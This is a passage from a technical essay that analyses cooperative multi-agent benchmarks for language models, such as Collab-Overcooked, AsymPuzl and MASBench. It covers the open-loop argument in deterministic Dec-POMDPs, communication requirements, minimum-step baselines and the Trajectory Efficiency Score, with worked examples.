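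Alice could try to infer the recipe from Bob's requests, or Bob could describe it or tell her what to do. A delivered soup doesn't show which of these happened.

### The open-loop argument

Making the kitchen harder to see would not necessarily make the task harder for an ideal team. The reason is a result about open-loop policies, which are fixed scripts that ignore observations. A closed-loop policy, by contrast, uses what the agent observes. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, state the result for any Dec-POMDP whose start and transitions are deterministic. With a finite number of actions and a limited number of steps, the argument goes like this:

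1. Every episode begins in the same state, s₀.
2. The transitions involve no chance, so a state and a joint action lead to exactly one next state.
3. It follows that the sequence of joint actions determines every state the team passes through, and so the total reward. Call this total G(a₀, a₁, …, a_H₋₁), where each aₜ is a joint action.
4. There are finitely many such sequences, so at least one of them earns the highest possible total, G*.
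5. Whatever a team observes, and even if it acts at random, it ends up playing one of these sequences. Its expected reward is an average of their totals, which can't be more than G*.
6. The best sequence can be divided into one list of actions for each agent. To find its next action, an agent needs to know only which list is its own and what time step it is.

So there is an optimal joint plan that depends only on the time step and the agent's identity. An ideal team can follow this plan without observations, so hiding them doesn't lower its performance.

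The argument shows that a good script exists, but not that the agents can find it. Someone has to know the rules well enough to write the script, and the agents need matching lists. Gessler and colleagues note that when agents can see the full state, each can work out all the best joint plans and perform its part of one. The agents then fail only if they pick incompatible plans. A better view of the kitchen wouldn't remove this uncertainty about the partner.

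The result also depends heavily on the fixed start. Suppose each episode begins with one of n equally likely goals, and no script achieves more than one of them. A pair that can't observe the goal then succeeds with probability at most 1/n, however well it plans.

### Blind agents in StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues tested the argument on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperative reinforcement learning. Its 14 scenarios are small battles from the video game *StarCraft II*. Each agent controls one unit with a limited field of view, and the team fights the game's built-in AI. Although the results are dated and come from reinforcement learning agents rather than language models, they show how a benchmark can look partially observable while hardly testing how agents use their observations.

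The researchers trained some agents in the usual way and others that received only the time step and their own identity, with no information about any unit's position or health. These blind agents did worse overall, but in several scenarios they won as often as the agents that could see, and in others they still won often. At least one blind team learned a good policy in all but four scenarios.

This was possible because each scenario always began with the same units in the same places, so agents could learn one sequence of moves and repeat it with little variation. SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomises the units and their starting positions. Blind agents failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps, including those where agents with normal observations won often.

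An agent that follows a script also depends on its partners following theirs. In the 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues trained teams of four agents to predict one another's actions. Agents that could observe their neighbours' previous actions scored between 9.6 and 10.0. Blind agents still scored between 8.9 and 9.2 because they had settled into predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two members of each team with agents that followed their own fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of team, so even the agents that could observe their neighbours had evidently relied on shared habits.

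The researchers then trained new agents alongside partners that repeated a cycle of actions and started each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle, but blind agents could not.

### A script for the soup

The open-loop argument applies to Collab-Overcooked once Alice has received the recipe. The agents' hands and the utensils start empty. As Sun and colleagues describe the rules, the same actions always have the same effects, and baking and cooking take a fixed number of steps. Only the order varies, and Bob knows it from the start.

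The reference trajectory for Baked Pumpkin Soup already provides most of a script. With waits added at the right points, two simple programs could deliver the soup by executing fixed lists of actions, without observing the kitchen.

Alice doesn't need the whole recipe, since Bob could dictate her seven actions at the start. If both agents already had scripts for all 30 dishes, he would only need to name the dish, which takes less than five bits (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9). The only information an ideal team would have to share is therefore a single fact that one agent can tell the other at the start, and the remaining work is making the plan and following it.

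### Why real agents still need to look

Unlike an ideal team, however, language models make mistakes, and a mistake can make the rest of the script useless. When Alice tried to cut the eggplant without putting it on the board, Bob would have gone to collect slices that didn't exist if he had been following a script. But he could see in his next observation that she still had a whole eggplant, and ask her to put it on the board.

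The Dec-POMDP notation shows why this weakens the argument. From agent 1's point of view, the partner is part of the environment, so the chance of reaching state s′ after its action a₁ is

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | τ₂) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where the sum covers every action a₂ that the partner might take. Even if the kitchen involves no chance, P₁ does whenever the partner's choices vary. Sun and colleagues ran most of the open models at a temperature of 0.7, which means that the same prompt could produce different actions on different runs.

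Small error rates add up quickly. If each of the soup's 16 actions had an independent 95% chance of being right, the agents would complete the script without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). The experiments also suggest that perfect runs were rare. GPT-4o failed most of the tasks when Sun and colleagues set the time limit to the shortest possible completion time. A run can miss that limit through hesitation as well as error, but after either one, the partners' timetables no longer match.

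Observation therefore matters in Collab-Overcooked because it lets agents recover. They do this by reading a complete description of the kitchen, which is easier than inferring what has happened out of sight. Even so, models often failed to use the description. In a separate test on third-level recipes, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B more often asked for actions too early, or for actions that belonged to an earlier stage, as the recipe went on. Missing information about the kitchen can't explain these errors, because the prompts contained its full state.

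A pair of models that makes fewer mistakes also has less to recover from, and so less use for observation. In this respect, the kitchen becomes a weaker test as models improve.

### Tests for a designer

The easiest way to check whether an environment requires observation is to replay a reference trajectory, with waits added, and see whether it succeeds in every episode. This doesn't require a language model. If the trajectory always succeeds, the environment doesn't require observation, and the designer can fix this by randomising the starting positions, the goal or the effects of actions. OvercookedV2, for example, draws a new recipe for each episode, shows it only to agents near an indicator, and can randomise where they start.

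A designer can also hide the observation from the agents and measure how much worse they do. For language models, this means replacing the description of the kitchen with the step number and leaving the recipe and messages unchanged. An agent can still reconstruct much of what it can no longer see from the log of past actions, so the designer should also test the agents without the log.

A task doesn't need observation if agents do well blind. Poor blind performance doesn't prove that observation is needed, because the agents may have failed to find a fixed sequence of actions that works. On one SMAC map, blind agents trained with one algorithm learned nothing, while those trained with another did well.

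Removing memory tests whether agents need information from earlier steps. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) compared trained agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Memory reliably improved results in only 16 of the 37. It made no reliable difference in any of the 16 Overcooked kitchens, including the 11 from OvercookedV2. In those kitchens, the agents apparently needed only their current observations to reach the scores they did.

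Hiding information may not create a need for teamwork, even in a random environment. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's choices and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation. A designer can check this by giving a model only what one agent sees and asking it to guess the hidden fact. If it guesses much better than chance, the fact can be inferred from that agent's observation.

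The 2026 study by Tessera and colleagues looks for the same thing in behaviour. It measures how much agent 1's history and current observation help to predict agent 2's action, beyond what agent 2's own history and observation already reveal:

I(τ₁, o₁ ; a₂ | τ₂, o₂)

Here I is conditional mutual information, o₁ and o₂ are the current observations, and the histories τ₁ and τ₂ stop just before them. To allow for chance, the researchers compared each value with one from shuffled actions. The measure exceeded that baseline in one of five original Overcooked kitchens and nine of 11 OvercookedV2 kitchens, as expected from a redesign that gave some agents private information. But it also exceeded the baseline in two-thirds of the old-style StarCraft maps and two-thirds of the new-style ones, so the StarCraft redesign may have done less to create private information than its designers intended.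 These figures describe particular trained agents, and others could give different results on the same tasks. A statistical link between two agents also doesn't prove that one influenced the other.

The program around the agents can also reveal hidden facts to them. Ellis and colleagues built a version of SMACv2 in which only the first agent to spot an enemy could continue to see it. At first this made little difference to the results. The game still gave every agent a list of its legal actions, which showed the enemies within range. The task became harder only after the researchers removed the list and added a sixth agent to each team of five.

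Error messages could cause the same problem in a kitchen. Suppose Bob can't see Alice's side, and the dispenser sometimes runs out of pumpkins. No fixed script would work every time, and Bob would need Alice to tell him about the shortage. But if the program rejected his request with a message that no pumpkins were left, he would find out without her.

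## What the agents must tell each other

Agents have to communicate when one of them needs information that only its partner has and that the surrounding program doesn't provide. How much they have to say varies a lot between benchmarks. It helps to work out the minimum they must say to complete the task, then compare that with what the rules allow and what the researchers score.

### Recipes and requests

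In Collab-Overcooked, Bob could use one short message to tell Alice everything he knows about the task that she doesn't. She already sees the whole kitchen and lacks only his recipe, which for Baked Pumpkin Soup is about 40 words long. If he copied it into his first message, later prompts would repeat it, so she could keep consulting it and plan her own work.

Sun and colleagues instead use Bob's requests to score how well one agent initiates collaboration and the other responds. A program can compare `request(cut(chopping_board0))` with the reference trajectory much more easily than it could compare "could you slice that for me?" The message accompanying a request is free text, and no score depends directly on what it contains. Bob gets no credit for sharing a fact, such as that the soup will need a dish, and Alice gets none for asking what comes next or admitting that she isn't sure what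 Bob wants.

Such messages affect the scores only if they change what the agents do. Suppose Bob sends the recipe and Alice performs all seven of her actions without being asked. The pair gets full credit for finishing the soup, but Bob gets none for initiating, because that score counts requests that advance the task. If he instead makes seven correct requests and explains nothing, he gets full marks for initiating. The initiating score therefore measures how well an agent gives orders in a set format, which is only one way of telling a partner what it needs to know.

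The prompt also steers Bob towards giving orders, since it includes an instruction to accompany any request with a message about what to do. In the four case studies that Sun and colleagues print, his messages just repeat his requests in a sentence or two, and Alice sends none.

### Two halves of one puzzle

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) replaces the kitchen with a puzzle that involves little except exchanging information. The puzzle is a row of positions, each containing a coloured shape. Alice sees which shape is in each position, but not the colours. Bob sees the shapes with their colours, but in random order. Each agent has its own draft of the solution, which its partner can't see. In each turn, Alice sends a message and edits her draft, and then Bob does the same. They succeed when both drafts are correct.

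The agents can solve a puzzle of any size with one message each. Alice lists the shapes in order, and Bob lists their colours. With five positions, there are 5! = 120 possible orders, so each agent is missing about 6.9 bits of information (log₂ 120). With 20 positions, each is missing about 61 bits, which still fits into a short message. The agents have twice as many turns as there are positions, so they can also succeed by exchanging one fact per turn, with some room for mistakes.

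GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle in the tests, from three positions to 20. They usually needed only two turns because both agents sent everything they had. The other models tended to send one piece of information at a time. GPT-4o solved 80% of the puzzles with five positions but only 17% of those with 20, even though the turn limit rose from ten to 40. The agents saw only the latest message from each side, so an agent could lose any fact it didn't enter in its draft straight away. This made it risky to spread information over many turns.

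GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 11B solved none of the two-agent puzzles. Both could do the underlying matching, since a single agent with both views solved at least 80% of the puzzles with either model. But when paired, the agents tended to ignore each other's messages. In one conversation, two Llama agents kept repeating themselves. GPT-3.5 rarely changed its draft, even though the draft was wrong. Llama changed each position more than four times on average, when one change is enough.

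Some failures came from wrong assumptions about what the partner could see. In one GPT-4o conversation, Alice asked Bob to confirm a draft he couldn't access. With an early version of the prompt, some agents didn't share their information at all. Cadet and colleagues suspected that these agents thought their partner could see their actions, so they added an explanation that the partner receives only the message.

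They also varied the feedback that agents received after each turn. GPT-4o's success rate on five-position puzzles rose from 43% without feedback to 63% when agents learned which positions in their own drafts were wrong. But Claude 3.5 solved 83% of the puzzles when both agents learned whether each draft was correct, and only 37% when they also learned which positions were wrong in both drafts. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded the agents with information they couldn't interpret. For example, if Alice learns that Bob's third position is wrong, she still doesn't know what he has put there.

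This harm didn't affect every model. GPT-4o fell from 80% to 57%, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 90% to 97%. Each condition had only 30 puzzles, so of these changes, only Claude 3.5's drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Asking, sharing and guessing

Messages in AsymPuzl have no penalty except the turns they use, and each agent learns from the prompt what kind of information its partner has. Both conditions change in the game used in Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025). *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* adapts this game from Einstein puzzles, a type of logic puzzle. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner, and each can reach only the two bins on its own side. They have to put four to six objects in the right bins. For example, a rule may require two objects to be in the same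 bin or on the same diagonal. The full set of rules has exactly one solution, but each player gets only some of the rules and doesn't know which ones its partner has.

On each turn, a player can move an object, share a rule or ask about an object, so talking uses up some of the team's 30 moves. Peng and colleagues trained small open models on example games and tested them on 300 new ones. They also tried adding a verifier, a program that checks up to four moves proposed by the model and chooses the first valid one. It rejects physically impossible moves, messages that repeat known information, and placements that conflict with what the player could deduce from the rules it knows.

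The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. In all but the last row, the model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

| What the agents could do | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and share freely | 59% | 89% |
| Ask, and share only in reply | 57% | 83% |
| Share but not ask | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 38% | 54% |
| Neither, without written reasoning | 85% | 94% |

Asking was more useful than sharing. When agents could share information at any time, 60% of their messages were redundant if they could also ask questions, and 79% if they couldn't. When agents shared only in reply to a question, fewer than 1% were redundant, because the question had already made clear what the partner lacked.

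The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the benchmark's design. Peng and colleagues divided the rules so that each player would need the other's information to finish, yet the most successful teams never exchanged any. With only four bins and 30 moves, agents can succeed by guessing, so an agent that guesses well doesn't need to communicate. This varied by model, and silent Qwen 2.5 7B agents without written reasoning succeeded only 35% of the time.

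Peng and colleagues argue that the silent agents succeeded without really learning the rules. The error rates are weak evidence for this, because without the verifier, the silent Llama agents misapplied the rules in 30% of their moves, compared with 35% to 38% for the communicating agents. The better argument against silence is that it was slow. With the verifier, silent teams took 1.68 times as many steps as an ideal solution, compared with 1.25 times for agents that shared information only in reply.

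Partners also need compatible ways of communicating. When Peng and colleagues paired an agent that could only share information with one that could only ask and reply, the pair succeeded just 41% of the time, even with the verifier. The first agent couldn't ask for the second agent's rules, and the second couldn't volunteer them, so half of the information couldn't be passed on.

Twelve students who played with the agents completed every game, even with silent ones. But they took 1.86 times the ideal number of steps with silent agents, compared with 1.33 to 1.41 with the others. They also tended to find an agent's behaviour more confusing if it never volunteered information.

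### Why naming an action can lose information

A request in Collab-Overcooked names an action, as does a recommendation such as "go left". *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents who tell each other only their preferred actions can settle on the wrong one, even if both reason perfectly.

In their example, Alice and Bob have to choose between action 0 and action 1. Three fair coins, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each come up +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

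p = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Alice speaks first, then Bob, and then Alice makes the final choice. Both know the formula. Suppose that b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1, and that they can name only the action they currently think is more likely to be correct:

1. Alice knows b₁. The last two terms contain b₂, which she can't see, so for her they average out to zero. She puts the probability of action 1 at 0.5 + 0.20 = 0.70 and says "1".
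2. Bob infers that b₁ = +1, and he knows that b₂ = −1. He can't see b₃, so for him the last term averages out to zero. He puts the probability at 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55 and also says "1".
3. Alice learns nothing from this. If b₂ had been +1, Bob's probability would have been 0.85, and he would still have said "1". She stays at 0.70 and chooses action 1.
4. With all three coins, the probability is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 was the better choice.

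Now suppose they exchange probabilities. Bob says "0.55". Alice knows that he would have said "0.85" if b₂ were +1, so b₂ must be −1. She combines this with b₃, which she already knew, gets 0.45 and chooses action 0.

The table shows all four cases with b₁ = +1. If b₁ = −1, every probability p becomes 1 − p, and the preferred actions switch.

| b₂ | b₃ | Bob's probability | Bob's action | Probability given all three coins | Best action |
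|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 | **0** |
| −1 | −1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Action messages therefore lead to the wrong decision in one case out of four. Talking for longer wouldn't help. Shi and colleagues prove that whenever the first weight is larger than the second, every action message only repeats what Alice's first one revealed about b₁.

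In this example, agents that send action messages choose the worse action a quarter of the time, but they lose little accuracy because that action still has a 45% chance of being correct in those cases, against 55% for the better one. Overall, they are right 70% of the time with action messages and 72.5% with probabilities.

Bob could also tell Alice that his coin came up −1, which would work as well as giving her probabilities. An action can leave out some of what Bob knows, because two different states of knowledge can lead to the same action. This matters less in Collab-Overcooked, where Bob has the recipe and sees the whole kitchen, so he has few doubts that a request could fail to convey.

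### Probabilities from language models

The example assumes that Alice can take Bob's number at face value. She can do so only if his probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often he is right. For example, the actions he gives a 70% chance should be correct about 70% of the time.

A biased number can mislead Alice. Suppose Bob understates his evidence by half and is also swayed by Alice, adding her lean of 0.20 towards action 1 to his answer. He then reports 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.725 instead of 0.55. Alice expects either 0.55 or 0.85, and 0.725 is closer to 0.85, so she infers the wrong coin. But if Bob always distorts his answers this way, she could learn to correct for it, because 0.55 would become 0.725 and 0.85 would become 0.875, which are still different.

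Shi and colleagues tested this idea on a 6×6 version of the split maze from Davidson and colleagues, in which the agents exchange four messages before each move. One wrong move ends the attempt. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4 mini, sent either a preferred move or a probability for each of the four directions.

Asking the models for probabilities worked about as well as exchanging moves, or worse, for three of them, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini. A small neural network trained on 100 other mazes then corrected the stated probabilities, using both the agent's own numbers and the partner's previous message. With this correction, every model's average success rate was at least double its rate with the raw probabilities.

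But some of this gain had little to do with teamwork. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, the trained correction worked about as well as a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right, and for GPT-5 it worked slightly better than that rule. So the experiment shows that raw probabilities are unreliable messages, but it shows less clearly how much calibrated ones help agents pool what they know.

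GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano almost never got through the maze, even when agents received their partner's full response instead of a list of probabilities. Yet GPT-5.4 nano solved more than 85% of the mazes when given the complete map. A long description can contain everything the partner needs and still be hard to use, for instance if the agents mix up rows and columns, as some did in the original maze study.

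### Message rules and memory in MASBench

Chu and colleagues designed MASBench to compare ways of organising communication across three types of task. In Reasoning, two agents answer a question when each has only part of the evidence. In Scheduling, five agents with private calendars try to find a time for a 20-minute meeting. In the third, the grid game with local views, four to eight agents carry resources to warehouses.

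For Reasoning, the researchers compared free conversation with messages in which agents had to tag each line as a question, a reply or a final answer. One problem asked which of two fictional authors had won more of certain awards. In free conversation, Alice saw no awards for one author in her documents, assumed the author had won none, and gave the wrong answer before Bob had said anything. With tags, she first asked Bob, who had the information about the missing awards.

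Across five models, the tags cut the length of messages by 45% to 73% and raised scores by 1.5% to 28%. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose only from 54.4 to 55.2 out of 100, but its messages shrank from 716 tokens to 208. The instructions for tagged messages also included a request to be concise, which probably explains part of the reduction.

To protect privacy, Chu and colleagues forbid the scheduling agents from publishing their calendars. The agents have to propose times and check them instead, so it is important that they remember earlier proposals. Scheduling would be easy if they could publish their calendars. Five days contain 720 ten-minute slots, so each calendar is 720 yes-or-no entries, and a single round of messages would reveal every possible meeting time.

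The table shows the share of 200 problems that each team solved, with the average number of message tokens in brackets.

| Model | Free conversation | With memory | With memory and structured messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 22.5% (418) | 38% (572) | 63% (905) |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% (515) | 40% (1,168) | 63.5% (1,044) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% (999) | 36.5% (1,805) | 62.5% (933) |
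| GPT-5 nano | 1% (1,116) | 2% (1,763) | 42% (2,942) |

"Memory" here means two things: a shared record of the times the agents have proposed and rejected, and a list of each agent's free periods in place of its list of appointments. In a separate test, the shared record accounted for nearly all of DeepSeek's gain from memory, but only about half of Gemini's.

The structured messages keep the conversation orderly and help the agents reach agreement. The agents first name the half-days when they have the most time, then propose exact times within the most popular ones, and finally vote on a numbered list using ones and zeros. In one set of calendars, everyone was free at 08:00 on the fourth day. The team with memory alone found this time and four agents accepted it, but the fifth repeated it without saying yes, and the team ran out of rounds. The team with structured messages agreed on the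 same time in the third round.

Chu and colleagues wrote this search procedure themselves, and the agents only had to carry it out. The rise from 22.5% to 63% therefore shows how much better DeepSeek does when given a procedure for five people to arrange a meeting, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek could devise one.

In the grid game, memory helped some teams more than talking did. DeepSeek teams scored 18.6 out of 100 with neither. Remembering what they had seen raised the score to 50.1 without messages. Adding structured messages and letting agents decide when to write and to whom raised it to 60.1. Messages could also mislead agents. In one game, an agent at a warehouse could see there was no room for sand but tried to unload it anyway because a teammate had earlier reported space.

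The token counts cover only the text that agents send each other and leave out the tokens they use to decide whether to write. GPT-5 nano sent fewer tokens when it chose its recipients than when the program picked them at random, but it generated more in total.

A score on a coordination task depends on the message rules and memory as well as the model. DeepSeek led Qwen-Plus by nine points in free conversation, but the lead disappeared once both had memory and structured messages. On a smaller set of 60 scheduling problems, Qwen-Plus solved 22% and 23% in two general-purpose multi-agent frameworks, and 58% in the framework Chu and colleagues built for the task.

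The same caution applies to Collab-Overcooked, which uses a request format and simple memory. Researchers could measure how much this matters by changing only what passes between the agents while keeping the model and the kitchen the same. One version could give Alice the recipe at the start, another could let Bob send only requests, and a third could let both talk freely without asking Bob to phrase anything as an order.

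## Minimum-step baselines and the scores built on them

A success rate measures only whether a team finished the task. To judge how well the team worked, researchers usually compare its performance with the shortest joint plan, the sequence of joint actions that completes the task in the fewest time steps.

### Elapsed time and total actions

In Dec-POMDP notation, a joint plan of length T is a sequence of T joint actions. In a deterministic environment, the minimum T* is the length of the shortest joint plan that takes the team from the starting state s₀ to a state where the task is complete.

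T* measures elapsed time, so a time step counts as one whether both agents act or one of them waits. Total actions is a separate measure that counts everything either agent does except wait.

The plan with the fewest total actions doesn't always take the fewest time steps. Suppose a soup needs two vegetables, and each must be picked up, chopped and put in the pot. A lone cook needs six actions, which take six time steps if each action takes one. A helper who can't reach the pot could chop the second vegetable in the meantime and leave it on a counter for the first cook to pick up. Together they would use eight actions but finish in five time steps.

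| Plan | Total actions | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| One cook prepares both vegetables | 6 | 6 |
| Each cook prepares one | 8 | 5 |

The pair finishes sooner but does more work, because the handover adds two actions.

In Collab-Overcooked neither agent can work alone, but the number of actions still differs from the elapsed time. The reference for Baked Pumpkin Soup has 16 actions. Suppose each takes one time step, baking and cooking take three more steps each, and Bob waits for both to finish. An ideal pair then delivers the soup in 19 steps. If Alice fetches the dish before the pumpkin, the pair still takes 16 actions, but the soup takes 21 steps. Sun and colleagues use elapsed time to set the time limit and lists of actions to score each agent.

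### Finding the minimum

In a small environment, breadth-first search can find T*, the minimum number of steps the task requires. It lists every state the team can reach in one step, then every new state the team can reach in two, and so on until a finished state appears. The step count at that point is T*.

The minimum number of steps is easy to compute for the split maze of Davidson and colleagues. The maze has 36 cells, and the agents agree on every move of a single shared position, so a search covers at most 36 states. The shortest paths in their main experiments average seven to nine steps. If two agents moved separately, the search would cover up to 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of positions. Adding ten movable objects with six possible places each would multiply that number by about 60 million (6¹⁰).

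Sun and colleagues wrote the reference trajectories for their 30 recipes by hand. They aimed for the fewest actions and let the agents work in parallel where that saved time.

This method depends on the annotators thinking of every good order. Sun and colleagues assume the annotators can because the recipes are so rigid, but acknowledge that in a more complex environment they could list only representative solutions, which could bias the scores. Even in this kitchen, the hardest recipes need three prepared ingredients, which Alice can prepare in 3! = 6 orders. She could also fetch the dish at any of four points before, between or after them, which makes 24 orders to compare for speed. A search program would be a useful check on the annotators' list.

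Some worlds are too large for either method. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of three to 20 agents in an online role-playing game with a map of 1,056 × 768 tiles, and has no computed minimum. For each task, a human annotator guesses a round budget, checks how many rounds two language models needed in successful pilot runs, and adjusts the budget until it seems challenging but feasible. The budgets run from 25 to 55 rounds. Because they reflect what the pilot models could do, a team that uses only half its budget may still be far from the best possible solution.

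### How much extra time to allow

Collab-Overcooked's time limit is the minimum time multiplied by a factor γ:

limit = γ × T*

For the 19-step soup, a factor of 1 would leave no spare time, 1.5 would leave nine spare steps and 2 would leave 19.

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with γ set to 1, 1.5 and 2. At γ = 1, a single lost step in the main chain of actions causes failure, and GPT-4o failed most of the tasks. At 1.5 or 2, it completed most of the tasks in the first four levels combined, although its success rate at level four was only 34% in the main experiments. More time made little difference for Llama on the harder recipes.

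The researchers chose γ = 1.5 partly to save money. They say it uses about 33% less computing than γ = 2, although the limit is only 25% shorter.

The factor determines how much inefficiency a successful team can get away with. A team that wastes a share w of its time needs T*/(1 − w) steps, so it finishes within the limit only if

w ≤ 1 − 1/γ

With γ = 1, a model can't waste any time. With γ = 1.5 it can waste a third of its time, and with γ = 2 it can waste half. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same γ. Varying γ also helps to diagnose failures. Extra time hardly helped Llama on the harder recipes, so its failures there weren't mainly due to slowness.

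### The Trajectory Efficiency Score

A time limit separates success from failure but gives no credit for a soup that was nearly ready. Sun and colleagues therefore compare what each agent did with its part of the reference, using a measure they call the Trajectory Efficiency Score (TES):

TES = (1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n)

- m is the number of actions in the agent's reference.
- n is the number of actions the agent actually took.
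- D is the number of reference actions the agent performed in the right order, counting from the first.
- β sets how much wasted actions matter compared with progress. The researchers use 0.95, so β² = 0.9025.

If a recipe has several references, the program calculates the score for each and keeps the highest.

Computing D means scanning the agent's actions in order for the first reference action, then scanning the actions after that match for the second, and so on until a reference action is missing. The agent's unmatched actions still count towards n, so they lower the score.

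The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of progress and economy. Progress, D/m, is the share of the reference that the agent completed. Economy, D/n, is the share of the agent's actions that were useful. Progress gets slightly more weight because β is slightly less than 1.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the score with a piece of tofu. The reference has five actions: pick up the tofu, put it on the chopping board, cut it, pick up the chopped tofu, and place it on the counter. The agent gets the first three right but then picks up an egg and places that on the counter. The fourth reference action never happens, so D is 3. With m = n = 5,

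TES = 1.9025 × 3 / (5 + 0.9025 × 5) = 5.7075 / 9.5125 = 0.60

ROUGE-L, a standard measure of how closely a generated text matches a reference text, gives 0.80 for the same actions. It measures the longest sequence of matches in the right order and can skip missing items, so it also counts the last action as a match. The command for placing something on the counter doesn't name the object, so the egg and the tofu produce the same line of text. TES avoids this mistake by counting only up to the first gap.

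The next table applies the formula to an agent whose reference has seven actions, like Alice's for the pumpkin soup.

| What the agent has done | n | D | TES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three actions | 3 | 3 | 0.59 |
| The first three, then a wrong one | 4 | 3 | 0.54 |
| The first four | 4 | 4 | 0.72 |
| All seven, plus three wasted actions | 10 | 7 | 0.83 |
| All seven and nothing else | 7 | 7 | 1.00 |

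An agent that stops after four correct actions has done 4/7 of its work, or 57%, but scores 0.72 because it wasted nothing:

TES = 1.9025 × 4 / (7 + 0.9025 × 4) = 7.61 / 10.61 ≈ 0.72

So an average of 0.72 doesn't mean that agents completed 72% of the task.

The formula leaves it unclear whether waiting counts as an action. Bob has to wait for the slices, the oven and the pot, but his reference for the soup contains no waits. If three waits counted towards n, a flawless Bob would score 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 pairs averaged about 0.97 on the easiest recipes, which suggests the scoring program ignores waits.

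### Scoring requests, responses and the whole team

The Incremental Trajectory Efficiency Score (ITES) is the change in an agent's TES when it takes another action:

ITES = TES after the action − TES before it

With the seven-action reference, an agent that has taken three correct actions has a TES of 0.59. A correct fourth action raises the TES to 0.72, an ITES of +0.13, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.54, an ITES of −0.05.

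The size of the change is hard to interpret. The first correct action adds 0.24 and the seventh only 0.08, although the soup needs both. But the benchmark's scores for collaboration use only whether the change is positive, and with a single reference this doesn't depend on β. A correct action replaces D and n with D + 1 and n + 1, which raises the score whenever

m + β²n > β²D

This is always true because D can't be larger than n. An action that doesn't match leaves D unchanged and increases n, which lowers the score of any agent that has made some progress.

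Sun and colleagues build three measures from these scores:

- Progress completeness is the average of the agents' TES at the end of the attempt.
- Initiating capability is the share of the required collaborations in which one agent made a request that would advance the task. The program calculates the ITES as if the partner had carried out the request, and counts the request as correct if the result is positive.
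- Responding capability is the share of the required collaborations in which the partner's actual response had a positive ITES.

If the soup requires seven collaborative actions and Bob correctly requests five of them, his initiating capability is 5/7, or 71%. A request he never makes lowers his score as much as a wrong one.

Progress completeness can rank a failed attempt above a successful one. Suppose Alice performs her seven actions perfectly, and Bob performs eight of his nine but hesitates so long that time runs out before he delivers the soup. Alice scores 1 and Bob 0.94, for an average of 0.97. In another attempt, the pair delivers the soup but each agent wastes three actions. Alice scores 0.83 and Bob 0.86, for an average of 0.85. The measure helps distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts, but readers also need the success rate.

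### Scores that don't need a list of references

Davidson and colleagues score the split maze by how far the team still has to go. Let a be the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and b the length of the shortest path to the goal from the last valid position that the team reached. Their "weighted outcome" is

(a − b) / a

If the shortest path has eight moves and the team stops two moves from the goal, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A team that reaches the goal scores 1, and one that never leaves the start scores 0. A team that ends up ten moves from the goal scores −0.25.

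This approach gives every valid route full credit without anyone having to list the routes, but it doesn't penalize wasted moves. In one maze, two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 visited almost every open cell and took all 50 turns to reach the goal. The printed map has a nine-move route, but both routes score 1 because they reach the goal.

Partial-credit scores can also be much higher than success rates. Pairs of GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.39 on the weighted outcome but reached the goal in only 1% of their attempts.

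Shu and colleagues have neither references nor a distance to measure, so their score, Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, works backwards from the result. It starts with the actions that directly achieved the goal. A language model then goes back through the rounds and identifies earlier actions that made any of these possible, then actions that made those possible, and so on. The score is the fraction of all actions that contributed. In one example, a lumberjack hands logs to a woodworker and a wizard, who need them for crafting. The team takes 27 actions, of which 12 contribute, so it scores 0.44.

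The best of the four main models, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.32. Shu and colleagues take this to mean that fewer than a third of its actions contributed to completing the tasks. That understates how efficient the successful teams were, because every failed attempt scores zero and Gemini succeeded only 52% of the time. Its average in successful attempts must have been about 0.62 (0.32/0.52). Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.294 overall and succeeded in 45% of the tasks, or about 0.65 per success, so Gemini's higher overall score came from succeeding more often.

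A team can get a high score of this kind without finding a short solution. If the lumberjack's logs pass through three unnecessary teammates, every handover counts as a contribution because it makes the next one possible.

### When a good route isn't on the list

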